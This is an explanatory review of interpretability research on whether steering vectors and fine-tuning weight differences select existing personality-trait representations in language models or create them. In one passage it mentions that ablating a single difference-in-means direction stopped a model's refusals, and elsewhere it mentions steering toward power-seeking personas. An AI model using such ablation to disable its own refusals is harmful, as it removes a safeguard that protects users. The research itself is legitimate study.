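# Trait representations in pretrained language models: do steering vectors select them or create them?

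## Models, traits and the two kinds of vector

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can change the character of that text without changing the request by adding a vector, which is a list of numbers, either to the network's internal state while it runs or to the weights that define it. Some vectors make the model chatty, while others make it flatter the user or recommend cruelty. Researchers have not settled whether a vector for a trait such as extraversion strengthens something the model already learned from its training text or adds the trait itself.

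In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) built vectors for five personality traits and concluded that these "highlight trait-relevant features in the base model" and do not fully encode the traits. This is the selection reading, in which a steering vector makes the model use a trait representation it already has. On the creation reading, the vector itself carries the information that makes up the trait. Papers in this literature use "base model", "trait" and "vector" for different things, so testing either reading requires care with these terms.

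### From pretraining to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining. Developers run the network on a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The result is a base model, which continues text but is not specifically trained to be helpful. Given a customer's complaint about a late parcel, it may write three more complaints, because complaints often appear together on web pages.

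Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, so that the model can handle longer documents. The paper calls the result a finished base model only after all three stages. The midtraining data include instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. So a base model may have been trained on more than raw web text, and a trait representation in the finished Olmo 3 base model could come partly from assistant-style examples. To rule that out, a researcher has to look at a checkpoint (a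 saved copy of the weights) from before midtraining.

Several kinds of further training turn a base model into an instruct model, which follows instructions and answers as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3's developers used a version called direct preference optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The rewards are called "verifiable" when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code.

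### Hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, the hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how these lists relate to one another. Each layer reads the running hidden state and adds its own output to it, so that after layer *l* the state is a sum:

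h(l) = h(0) + o(1) + o(2) + … + o(l)

Here h(0) is the token's initial encoding and o(k) is what layer k added. Their running sum, called the residual stream, has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

The additive design makes steering possible. A layer multiplies the stream's current value, h, by a matrix W of learned weights. If a researcher adds a vector v with strength c, the layer computes W(h + c·v) = Wh + c·Wv, leaving aside a rescaling step. Later layers process the added vector as they would an earlier layer's output, so any effect it has passes through weights that training had already fixed.

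### How researchers measure a trait

A trait is a disposition that shows in many responses, such as extraversion, or sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. Much of the research takes its traits from human psychology, particularly the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. John and Srivastava (1999), in *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, trace these five to the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people develop words for the personality differences that matter to them. In 1936, Allport and Odbert drew almost 18,000 terms from a dictionary. Later researchers had people rate themselves and others on much shorter lists, and statistical analysis of the ratings repeatedly produced five broad clusters.

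The Big Five dimensions were derived from the words people use to describe one another, so there is some reason to expect a network trained on text to represent them. This justifies looking for those representations but doesn't show that they exist.

The Big Five Inventory measures the five dimensions with 44 short phrases, such as "Is talkative", "Worries a lot" and, for openness, "Is original, comes up with new ideas". *Open Models, Closed Minds?* (2024), a study of how well open language models mimic human personalities, reprints the list. People's scores are steady. John and Srivastava report an average correlation of .85 between two sittings three months apart.

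Language models often give unreliable answers when rating themselves, so Sun and colleagues replaced the self-rating form with an interview. They took the format from Wang, Xiao and colleagues' *InCharacter* (2023). *InCharacter* tested role-playing models on 32 characters and 14 psychological scales, and the measured personalities matched people's view of the characters with up to 80.7% accuracy. Each item becomes a question, such as "Are you outgoing, sociable?" The model, under a standing instruction to imagine that it is a real person, answers in its own words, and GPT-4o scores the answers from 1 to 5. As a check, ten people scored 400 of the same answers. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at .92 and with one another's at .85. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 2.80 for extraversion in this interview, and 4.48 after fine-tuning on extraverted dialogue.

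In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) wrote a description and scoring rubric for each trait instead of using a questionnaire. They sampled ten responses to each of 20 neutral prompts and had a judge model score each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. The judge also scored coherence, to guard against counting garbled text as a success. The effect of a vector is the trait score with the vector minus the score without it.

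All these scores describe text a model produced under particular prompts. Whether they extend to other behaviour has to be tested, and for questionnaires the results are discouraging. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared instruct models' self-reports with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and conformity. About 24% of the trait-task associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from human studies, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prompting for an agreeable persona sharply raised self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on sycophancy.

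The choice of questionnaire accounts for some of this. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that even in humans, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds .20. They asked models about the specific behaviour being tested ("I intend to flip cards carefully", before a card game) and kept the questions and task in one conversation. The answers predicted behaviour in risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty tasks with an average correlation of .40. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour under the same conditions. Only 3 of 88 pairings reached significance, and only one of those was in the expected direction. When the questions and task came in separate conversations, even the specific questions stopped predicting sycophancy, apparently because the models had been responding to their own earlier answers.

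Judge models have a weakness too, since their ratings can agree with a model's self-reports more closely than people's ratings do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gathered 2,500 samples of open-ended behaviour and had both people and judge models rate them. People and judges agreed moderately (r = .51), while the models' self-reports barely correlated with the human ratings (r = .09). For one factor, responsiveness, self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at .53 but with people's at only .18. When a vector raises both a questionnaire score and a judge's score, the two results are therefore not fully independent.

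Even with better measurement, a perfect score would establish only that the vector changed the model's behaviour, not where the change came from. Two models could both reach 4.48 for extraversion, one through a representation learned in pretraining and the other through information supplied by the vector.

### Vectors in activation space: difference in means

A steering vector, in the usual sense, goes into the hidden states. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a widely used way to obtain one, from the difference between a model's internal activity when it shows a trait and when it does not. Moskvoretskii and colleagues follow the same procedure with small changes. They write prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it, and let the model respond to both. A judge model screens the responses, and the researchers discard those that miss the intended behaviour or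 make no sense. For each remaining response they average the hidden state at one chosen layer over the tokens that the model generated. They then average within each group and subtract:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for hidden states from responses that show the trait and h⁻ for those from responses that show its opposite. To steer, they add the vector at the same layer while the model writes its answer to some unrelated prompt:

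h ← h + c·v

The number c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes away from the trait.

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands. Two extraverted responses give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2). Two introverted responses give (1, 0) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 1). Then v = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1). If a new prompt produces the hidden state h = (2, 3), steering with c = 1 moves it to (5, 4), and steering with c = −1 moves it to (−1, 2).

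Suppose the first number tracks extraversion, the second tracks response length, and the extraverted responses were longer. The vector v = (3, 1) contains both differences, because subtraction cancels only what the two groups have in common. Steering with v therefore makes responses somewhat longer as well as more extraverted. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how closely v aligns with the pure extraversion direction (1, 0). It equals the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, here 3/√10, or about 0.95. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. In a real model, researchers don't have the pure direction to compare with, so they cannot directly measure how much of v comes from other differences.

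The strength c is also hard to compare across models, because the typical length of a hidden state varies between them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore use h ← h + c·μ·v/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ is the average length of a hidden state at that layer of the steered model. In the two-number example, with μ = 4 and c = 0.5, the added vector would have length 2 and be roughly (1.90, 0.63).

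### Vectors in weight space: what fine-tuning changed

Sun and colleagues' vectors are of another kind. They started from a collection of 100,000 dialogues with 10,000 for each of ten conditions, high and low on each of the Big Five. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each condition and subtracted the starting weights from the result:

φ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

θ′ = θ + α·φ

The symbol θ stands for all of a model's weights in one long list. Sun and colleagues call φ a personality vector. They took the operation from "task arithmetic", which Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2022 for adding abilities to a model or removing them. If θ is the starting model and α = 1, the sum is exactly the fine-tuned model. Values of α between 0 and 1 give a model between the two, and Sun and colleagues also tried values up to 2. The target θ can also be a model related to the starting one.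 Sun and colleagues added their English-trained vectors to a Korean-language model that other developers had built from the same Llama model.

Researchers add φ and v in much the same way, but the two differ greatly in size and in how they act on an input. In Llama-3.1-8B, v has 4,096 numbers, the size of a hidden state, whereas φ has about eight billion. If W is one layer's weight matrix, x is its input, and Δ is the part of φ that belongs to W, the new output is (W + αΔ)x = Wx + αΔx. The extra term depends on x, so fine-tuned weights can produce one change for a party invitation and a different one, or almost none, for an arithmetic problem. A steering vector adds the same c·v in both cases.

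Evidence about one kind of vector is therefore not yet evidence about the other. The conclusion about highlighting features concerns weight differences, although Sun and colleagues call these differences "steering signals". That conclusion could hold for φ but not for v, or the reverse.

### Two senses of "pretrained"

Sun and colleagues call their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, "pre-trained" and in places "base". They use "pre-trained" for any model as it was before the fine-tuning being studied, even if earlier training had already turned it into an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use "base" only for a model that has not yet been trained into an assistant.

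In the strict sense of "pretrained", the claim that "pretrained models already represent the Big Five" means that predicting text was enough to produce the representations. Sun and colleagues' experiments cannot rule out that instruction training produced them, because their starting model had already been instruction-trained. At most, the experiments support the weaker claim that the representations existed before the personality fine-tuning began.

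Instruction training changes trait scores. Han and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory to six base models and to the instruct model made from each. The instruct models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their scores also varied 40% less when the questions were repeated. Instruction training might only have strengthened or weakened representations left by pretraining, so these shifts don't show which stage created them. Still, nobody can infer a base model's trait profile from its instruct version.

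Base and instruct models also need different experiments. The original persona-vector method relies on a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "be evil", which base models aren't trained to follow. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead gave their base models a description of a character named Alex and a hypothetical situation to continue. The base-model vectors therefore come from stories about a third person, while the instruct-model vectors come from an assistant's replies to a user. If the two point in somewhat different directions, the cause may be this difference in text rather than later training.

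## What it means for a model to contain a trait, and for a vector to select or create it

The selection reading says that a model has the trait before anyone adds a vector, but "has" can mean several things. Researchers write that a model contains, encodes or represents a trait on the strength of quite different experiments, and some of these are much easier to pass than others. Four senses cover most of the literature, roughly from weakest to strongest:

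- A trait is readable if a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, can tell how strongly a text or character shows it.
- It is promptable if some prompt makes the model show it.
- It is steerable if adding a vector along some direction in the hidden states makes the model show it.
- It is used if the model itself relies on that direction when it reads or writes ordinary text.

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by removing it. If r is a direction of length 1, they replace each hidden state h with h − (h·r)r, which sets its component along r to zero. They then check whether the trait weakens more than when they remove a random direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from Arditi and colleagues' 2024 study of how models refuse harmful requests. One difference-in-means direction separated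 harmful from harmless prompts, and removing it also stopped the refusals.

Selection requires something close to use, because a vector can amplify a representation only if later layers already respond to it as the trait. Readability does not guarantee that they do. The problem with promptability is that a prompt can supply information about the trait. "Be extraverted" is two words long, so nearly everything about how extraverts talk must come from the model, whereas a three-page description with sample dialogue supplies much of that information.

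The usual difference-in-means procedure starts from responses that the model wrote under trait prompts, so it only yields vectors for traits that the model could already show when prompted. Finding many working vectors this way is weak evidence against the view that steering vectors create traits, because the procedure leaves out the traits that would test that view.

### What a probe can establish

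Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, studied whether personas can be read from hidden states and did not steer the models. They used statements written from the viewpoint of 14 personas, covering the Big Five, ethical theories and political views, and recorded the hidden state at each statement's last token in three instruct models. Statements that matched a persona ("Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks") separated most clearly from those that did not ("I am quiet and don't socialize much") in the final third of the layers. The two sets of statements use different words, so some of the separation may reflect vocabulary rather than a concept such as extraversion.

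A trained probe has weights of its own, so it may learn the task from its training examples even when the hidden states contain little of the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Pretraining cannot have taught the model these labels, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

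A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer scored almost the same on the real labels (97.2% and 97.3%), but the hidden-layer probe scored much higher on the random ones (92.8%, compared with 71.2%). Selectivity, the difference between a probe's scores on real and random labels, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The paper describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones, even though other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learned very little by itself. Hidden states carry the identity of each word, and the random labels depend only on that identity, so informative hidden states make the control task easier too.

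More recent controls shuffle labels only among examples that share a feature the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on written-out reasoning, where a state's position in the chain already predicts a good deal about its label. Its control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat that control. A trait study could do the same by shuffling extraversion scores only among characters from the same television series.

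*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the word "encode". A probe must recover the right answer, and the opposite answer when a minimal edit reverses the facts, while control directions stay at chance. On questions about cause and effect, the paper finds hidden states that meet this standard in models whose yes-or-no answers fail to express the same information. Even a well-controlled probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use in its answer.

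### The Big Five study: good probes, unreliable steering

A trait example comes from Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, among them Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and to explain each answer briefly. The answers gave every character five trait scores, and the explanations became a description of the character. The researchers then put each description in the prompt, asked ten general questions, and recorded the hidden states. For each trait and layer they averaged the states of characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression:

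s = w·a + b

Here s is the trait score, a is the averaged hidden state, and the fitted weights w are the trait direction.

A good fit to the characters' scores would be weak evidence that the model represents the traits. Ten items scored from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different totals per trait, while each of this model's hidden states has 8,192 numbers. With so many weights and so few data points, a regression can match almost any list of scores, including a shuffled one. For a better test on new material, Frising and Balcells gave the model adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. The directions separated the two groups cleanly, especially in the middle to late layers. So the traits were readable, and the directions had picked up more than the questionnaire's wording.

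To steer the model, the researchers added the directions to every layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token. They showed the model ten statements, five extraverted ("I am the life of the party") and five introverted ("I don't talk a lot"), and asked it to choose the five that fitted best. Directions fitted on the average hidden state of the prompt moved the choices steadily from introverted to extraverted as the steering strength rose. Directions fitted on the prompt's last token did not steer reliably, although these were the ones that had separated the adjectives well.

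Even the successful directions worked only in some settings. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. In open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision, Frising and Balcells saw little change, though they judged this by reading the outputs rather than scoring them. Above a strength of 0.4, the text became gibberish. The same model had played 406 characters from short prompts, with trait scores in the human range, so prompts could clearly elicit extraversion, while these directions could hardly produce it in free text.

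The weakness may be partly due to the method, since Frising and Balcells steered at a single token, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered throughout the answer. The study also covers only one model, an instruct model, so it doesn't settle what role pretraining plays.

### Why reading and steering come apart

Suppose again that a hidden state has only two numbers. The first equals the trait level plus the response length, and the second equals the response length alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the trait level, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). But when only the trait changes, the state moves along (1, 0). Pushing along (1, 0) therefore raises the trait alone, while pushing along (1, −1) also shortens the response.

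Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three instruct models. They built a series of directions ranging from the plain difference in means to one that, like a good probe, corrects for such correlated variation. They compared the directions at equal side effects, measured as the change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, the probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. A direction between the two steered better still, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

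Sadeghi and Becker did not test personality traits, but regression makes the same kind of correction for correlated variation. This correction may explain why the directions from the Big Five study steered less reliably than persona vectors usually do.

Part of what a probe picks up may also have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on those layers. Steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, with Qwen and Mistral in between. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unrestricted probes had relied partly on directions that predict the concept well but have little influence on what the model writes.

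A difference-in-means vector does not guarantee control either. Galeone and colleagues asked the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. From layer 5 onward, a probe could separate the two perfectly. But adding the difference-in-means vector, which should have made the model more cautious, made it refuse less and invent more. They also measured the angle between a detection direction and a refusal direction. It was nearly the same in the base and instruct models (cosines of 0.1197 and 0.1200), and they concluded that pretraining had set it. But they had built both directions from the output weights of hand-picked words, so the match may only show that instruction training barely changed those weights.

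*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) compares two traits in one model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model working as an agent with tools. The probes used features from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to decompose hidden states into many directions, with only a few active at a time. Both traits were almost equally readable at the same layer, where the probes explained 79.2% of the variation in eagerness to use tools and 79.5% of the variation in willingness to take risks. The tool-use vector increased tool calls. The risk vector made the model ask the user for help less often, but the model did nothing else instead.

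Whether a trait counts as steerable also depends on where researchers add the vector. Yap's vector for autonomy raised the number of unprompted tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario when added at every token, including those in the prompt. The same vector had no measurable effect when added only while the model wrote its output. A failed attempt therefore rules out the positions and strengths that the researchers tried, but may not rule out others.

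### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, make a different kind of containment claim. They looked for a subset of the model's weights that produces a persona when all the other weights are set to zero. The list of which weights to keep is called a mask.

The basic method needs no training. The researchers run the model on a small set of texts that fit the persona and record how active each input to each layer is on average. They then score every weight:

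S(i, j) = |w(i, j)| × A(j)

Here w(i, j) is the weight from input j to output i, and A(j) is the average size of input j on the persona's texts. Each output has one row of weights, and the mask keeps the highest-scoring weights in each row. Suppose a row has the weights 0.5, −2, 1 and 0.2, and the average inputs are 4, 0.4, 3 and 1. The scores are 2, 0.8, 3 and 0.2. Keeping half the row leaves 0.5 and 1, and removes −2, the largest weight in magnitude, because its average input is small. If the average inputs on another persona's texts are 1, 2, 3 and 1, the scores become 0.5, 4, 3 and 0.2, and the mask keeps −2 and 1 instead.

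A second scoring rule also accounts for the variance of each input. For opposed personas, such as seeking power and rejecting it, a contrastive version scores weights by the difference between the two sets of activations and assigns each important weight to one persona. A mask is a special case of a weight-difference vector rather than a steering vector, because φ is zero for every weight the mask keeps and −w for every weight w it removes.

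One test asked models to pick the response that fits a behaviour over one that fits its opposite. The accuracies for Llama-2-13B, in per cent, were:

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Identifying hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41.0 | 44.0 | 58.5 |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | 45.5 | 50.5 | 64.5 |
| Best mask | 56.5 | 66.0 | 96.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0 | 71.0 | 97.5 |

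Masks outperformed prompting and retrieval throughout, and fine-tuning outperformed masks. The ranking was the same on Llama-3-8B. Guessing between the two responses would score 50%, so the best power-seeking mask was only a little better than chance, and the prompts it outperformed were worse than chance. For wealth-seeking, the best mask scored 66.0% on the base model and 70.5% on the instruction-tuned version, so most of whatever the masks relied on was available without instruction training.

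Ye and colleagues also tried to produce the sixteen types of Myers-Briggs, a popular scheme that describes people with four either-or letters but lacks scientific validation. At best, 75% of the conversions succeeded, which corresponds to 12 of 16 types. The masks for opposite letters were very similar. On average, those for introversion and extraversion differed in 1.34% of their entries, and those for judging and perceiving in 0.76%.

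The masks did not separate INFJ from INFP or ISTJ from ESTJ. The model masked for INFJ behaved like INFP, and near the top of the network the hidden states for each pair had cosine similarities above 0.97. Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to weak separation between judging and perceiving and between intuition and sensing. That explanation fits INFJ and INFP, which differ only in judging versus perceiving, but not ISTJ and ESTJ, which differ only in introversion versus extraversion, the pair of letters with the largest difference between masks.

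### In the weights or in the choice of mask?

Choosing which weights to keep can itself put information into a network, as work on untrained networks shows. This casts doubt on the claim in the paper's title that the personality was in the model all along.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues gave a score to each weight in image-recognition networks with random weights, and kept only the highest-scoring 30% in each layer. They adjusted the scores through ordinary training on labelled photographs but never changed the weights. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand categories, a network that kept 20.6 million random weights classified 73.3% of test images correctly, the same as a conventionally trained network with 21.8 million weights.

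Their explanation is combinatorial. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of performing well, the chance that none of the network's S subnetworks does is about (1 − q)^S. S grows extremely fast with the size of the network, so a large enough network almost certainly contains a good subnetwork. Specifying which 30% of the full network's 69 million weights to keep takes up to about 61 million bits. Training gets those bits from the labelled photographs, so it would be odd to say that the random weights already contained the concept of a dog.

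The result extends to language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reused a single layer of random weights, applying a different trained mask each time. On German-to-English translation, the resulting model scored 29.45 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while a fully trained model scored 34.66. In *Slot Machines* (2021), an algorithm chooses each weight from eight fixed random values, and the resulting image classifier outperforms one trained in the usual way.

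The personality masks have much less freedom than these. No training step adjusts them towards the right answers, and every row of a weight matrix shares the same list of average inputs. For a matrix with 5,120 inputs, the persona's texts contribute only 5,120 averages, even though the mask covers millions of weights. The trained model computes those averages, so they depend on what it learned. The same formula probably would not produce introverted behaviour from random weights. Selection is therefore more plausible here than the comparison with random networks first suggests, but this argument rests on the masks' design, not on a measurement.

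Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, show how to measure how much of an ability is already in a model's pretrained weights. They trained masks that remove some of the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model, then repeated the training after resetting BERT's weights to random values. On working out a sentence's grammatical structure, the score was 86.86 with the pretrained weights, 54.31 when they reset everything except the word embeddings, and 39.84 when they reset those too, so most of the ability to parse was in the pretrained weights. For part-of-speech labels, the corresponding scores were 93.39, 87.53 and 71.53, so a mask could achieve most of the result with only the word embeddings pretrained.

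Cao and colleagues also varied the size of the mask. Their coarsest version used one yes-or-no choice for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, and it still scored high on both tasks. The small trained classifier on top contributes something, but 72 bits cannot hold the grammar of English, so the mask is almost certainly selecting something already in BERT.

A different control would test whether the particular mask matters. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), researchers removed whole components of BERT and found that randomly chosen subnetworks mostly performed as well as carefully chosen ones of the same size. A personality mask needs a similar comparison because pruning alone could change how a model answers. When prompted to seek wealth, the unmasked model answered that profit matters but shouldn't be a company's only goal, while two of the masked versions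 simply answered yes. A mask built from neutral text would show whether any pruning on that scale makes answers blunter. Ye and colleagues report no such comparison, and none with an untrained network.

In a causal test, Ye and colleagues masked Llama-3-8B to behave as an INFP, then restored the full weights of one component at a time. Restoring one early component moved the thinking-feeling score from 3/17 to 9/11, while restoring most attention components changed little. They treat this as evidence of a genuine pathway for the persona. The test shows which removals mattered most, but not whether the mask uncovered an INFP persona already in the model or created one, because restoring some of the weights should partly reverse the effect in either case.

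### Selecting, combining and supplying

The mask experiments suggest that, besides selecting or creating a trait, a vector could assemble one from parts the model already has.

Suppose the unsteered model uses a direction r for a trait. Any steering vector v can be written as a·r + u, where u is perpendicular to r. The vector selects the trait if adding a·r alone has the same effect as adding v, and adding u alone does not.

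The vector combines if the model has no direction for the trait as a unit but does use directions for its parts:

v ≈ a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₖrₖ

Cheerful pessimism might be such a trait. The model would already represent an upbeat tone and gloomy forecasts, and the vector would specify how to combine them.

A vector creates a trait if it contains content that the model's own representations lack. An extreme case would be a vector that someone tuned until the model recited a particular invented sentence.

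Combination needs a limit on k, the number of directions combined, because without one any vector would qualify. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, any vector, even a random one, can be written as a weighted sum of 4,096 independent directions. If a model used 100,000 directions, choosing one of them would take about 17 bits and choosing five would take about 76, plus a few more for the strengths. Specifying thousands of directions takes so much information that combining is hard to distinguish from supplying. The answer therefore also depends on how much information a single vector can carry.

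Adding two trait vectors and looking at the output is not enough to test for combination. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) tests for it more directly by extracting a vector for the joint trait and measuring how much of it the single-trait vectors explain. The paper also notes that adding vectors tends to work when they are nearly perpendicular, and cites Bhandari and colleagues (2026), who found that steering directions for the Big Five depend on one another.

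A vector's label can also be misleading. Yap made vectors for five traits, including persistence and deference, and found that all of them mainly moved the model along one axis between asking the user and acting alone. A researcher who tested only the persistence vector might report that the model has a representation of persistence, but Yap's evidence suggests that the vector selected something broader.

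### What each account predicts

The three accounts differ in what they predict for traits, models and stages of training that the vector's makers did not start from.

| Test | Selection | Combination | Creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait that pretraining text rarely or never shows | The vector fails or produces the nearest familiar trait | It works if familiar parts add up to the trait | It works about as well as for familiar traits, up to the vector's capacity |
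| An unrelated model, reached through a map between hidden states | It works if that model has the trait | It works if that model has the parts | It mostly fails, since the map need not preserve the added content |
| An early checkpoint of the same model | It works once the trait has appeared | It works once the parts have appeared | It works as soon as the model writes coherent text |

Researchers could invent the unfamiliar trait, such as a tendency to praise whatever the user mentioned first and doubt whatever came last. They would have to write the example responses themselves or describe the trait at length in a prompt. If the vector failed to produce the invented trait and only selected the nearest familiar one, the model should also show the familiar trait's other habits, such as flattering the user about everything.

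Transfer between models distinguishes the accounts only when the models are unrelated. Sun and colleagues' Korean-language model shared an ancestor with the original, so transfer should succeed under all three accounts. Sadeghi and Becker ran a harder test on models from three different families. They fitted a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's on neutral text without concept labels, then used it to transfer directions. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept less than the probes did.

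A vector whose content existed only in its own numbers should not transfer so well through such a map. The result therefore favours selection or combination for truthfulness and sentiment. The map may have caused some of the loss in steering effect, because it fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text. All three models were instruct models, so their agreement may not come from pretraining. Extraversion may not transfer equally well.

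Steering early checkpoints, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues have done, gives the most direct evidence of what pretraining contributes, but steering can fail there for several reasons. The checkpoint may represent the trait along a different direction from the finished model, so researchers also need to extract a vector from the checkpoint itself. The checkpoint may also write too poorly to show any trait. A failed vector supports selection only if the same checkpoint can already write fluently and responds to vectors for simpler properties, such as sentence length.

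## Evidence from hidden-state similarity

Sun and colleagues compared two models' hidden states layer by layer, found them similar, and concluded that a personality vector highlights features already in the model. They did not test unrelated models or early checkpoints. The vectors clearly change behaviour, and how they do so matters for judging the similarity argument.

### How the personality vectors behave

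Each of the ten vectors corresponds to the high or low end of one Big Five trait. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength (α = 1) gives back the fine-tuned model, while subtracting it (α = −1) should push the other way. The interview scores, from 1 to 5, were:

| Trait | Starting model | High vector added | Low vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
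| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

The researchers tried 20 strengths (α) of each vector, from 0.1 to 2.0. The trait score rose or fell steadily with α, with correlations above 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, whereas a rival method that adjusts individual neurons moved it only between 3.0 and 4.2. Strengths above 1 pushed the trait beyond the fine-tuned model's level. At α = 1 the low-agreeableness model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goal, and at α = 2 it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game". The kinds of words in the models' 300-word self-descriptions also shifted, so the effect was not limited to the questionnaire.

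Subtraction worked less well. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait's score, as expected. Subtracting a low-trait vector also lowered the score for all five traits in Sun and colleagues' results, although they write that the scores rose. Subtracting the low-openness vector, for instance, lowered openness from 4.24 to 3.44. Models with subtracted vectors also began to give disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings".

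Both results make sense if the high and low vectors for a trait have a large part in common:

φ(high) = s + t

φ(low) = s − t

The high and low vectors share a part, s, and t is the part that separates them. Subtracting either vector removes s. If the effects of s and t are additive, the average of the two subtractions gives the effect of losing s, which is a drop of between 0.7 and 1.4 points on every trait, including neuroticism. The disclaimers suggest that s includes talking like a person instead of an AI system. Subtracting the low vector always left a higher score than subtracting the high one, so t works as intended.

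The angles between the vectors are consistent with this. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.3 across the ten vectors, even though one might expect "high extraversion" and "low extraversion" to point in opposite directions. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the shared part accounts for (1 + c)/2 of the squared length. At c = 0.3 that is 65%, so most of what each fine-tuning run changed did not depend on which end of the trait it trained.

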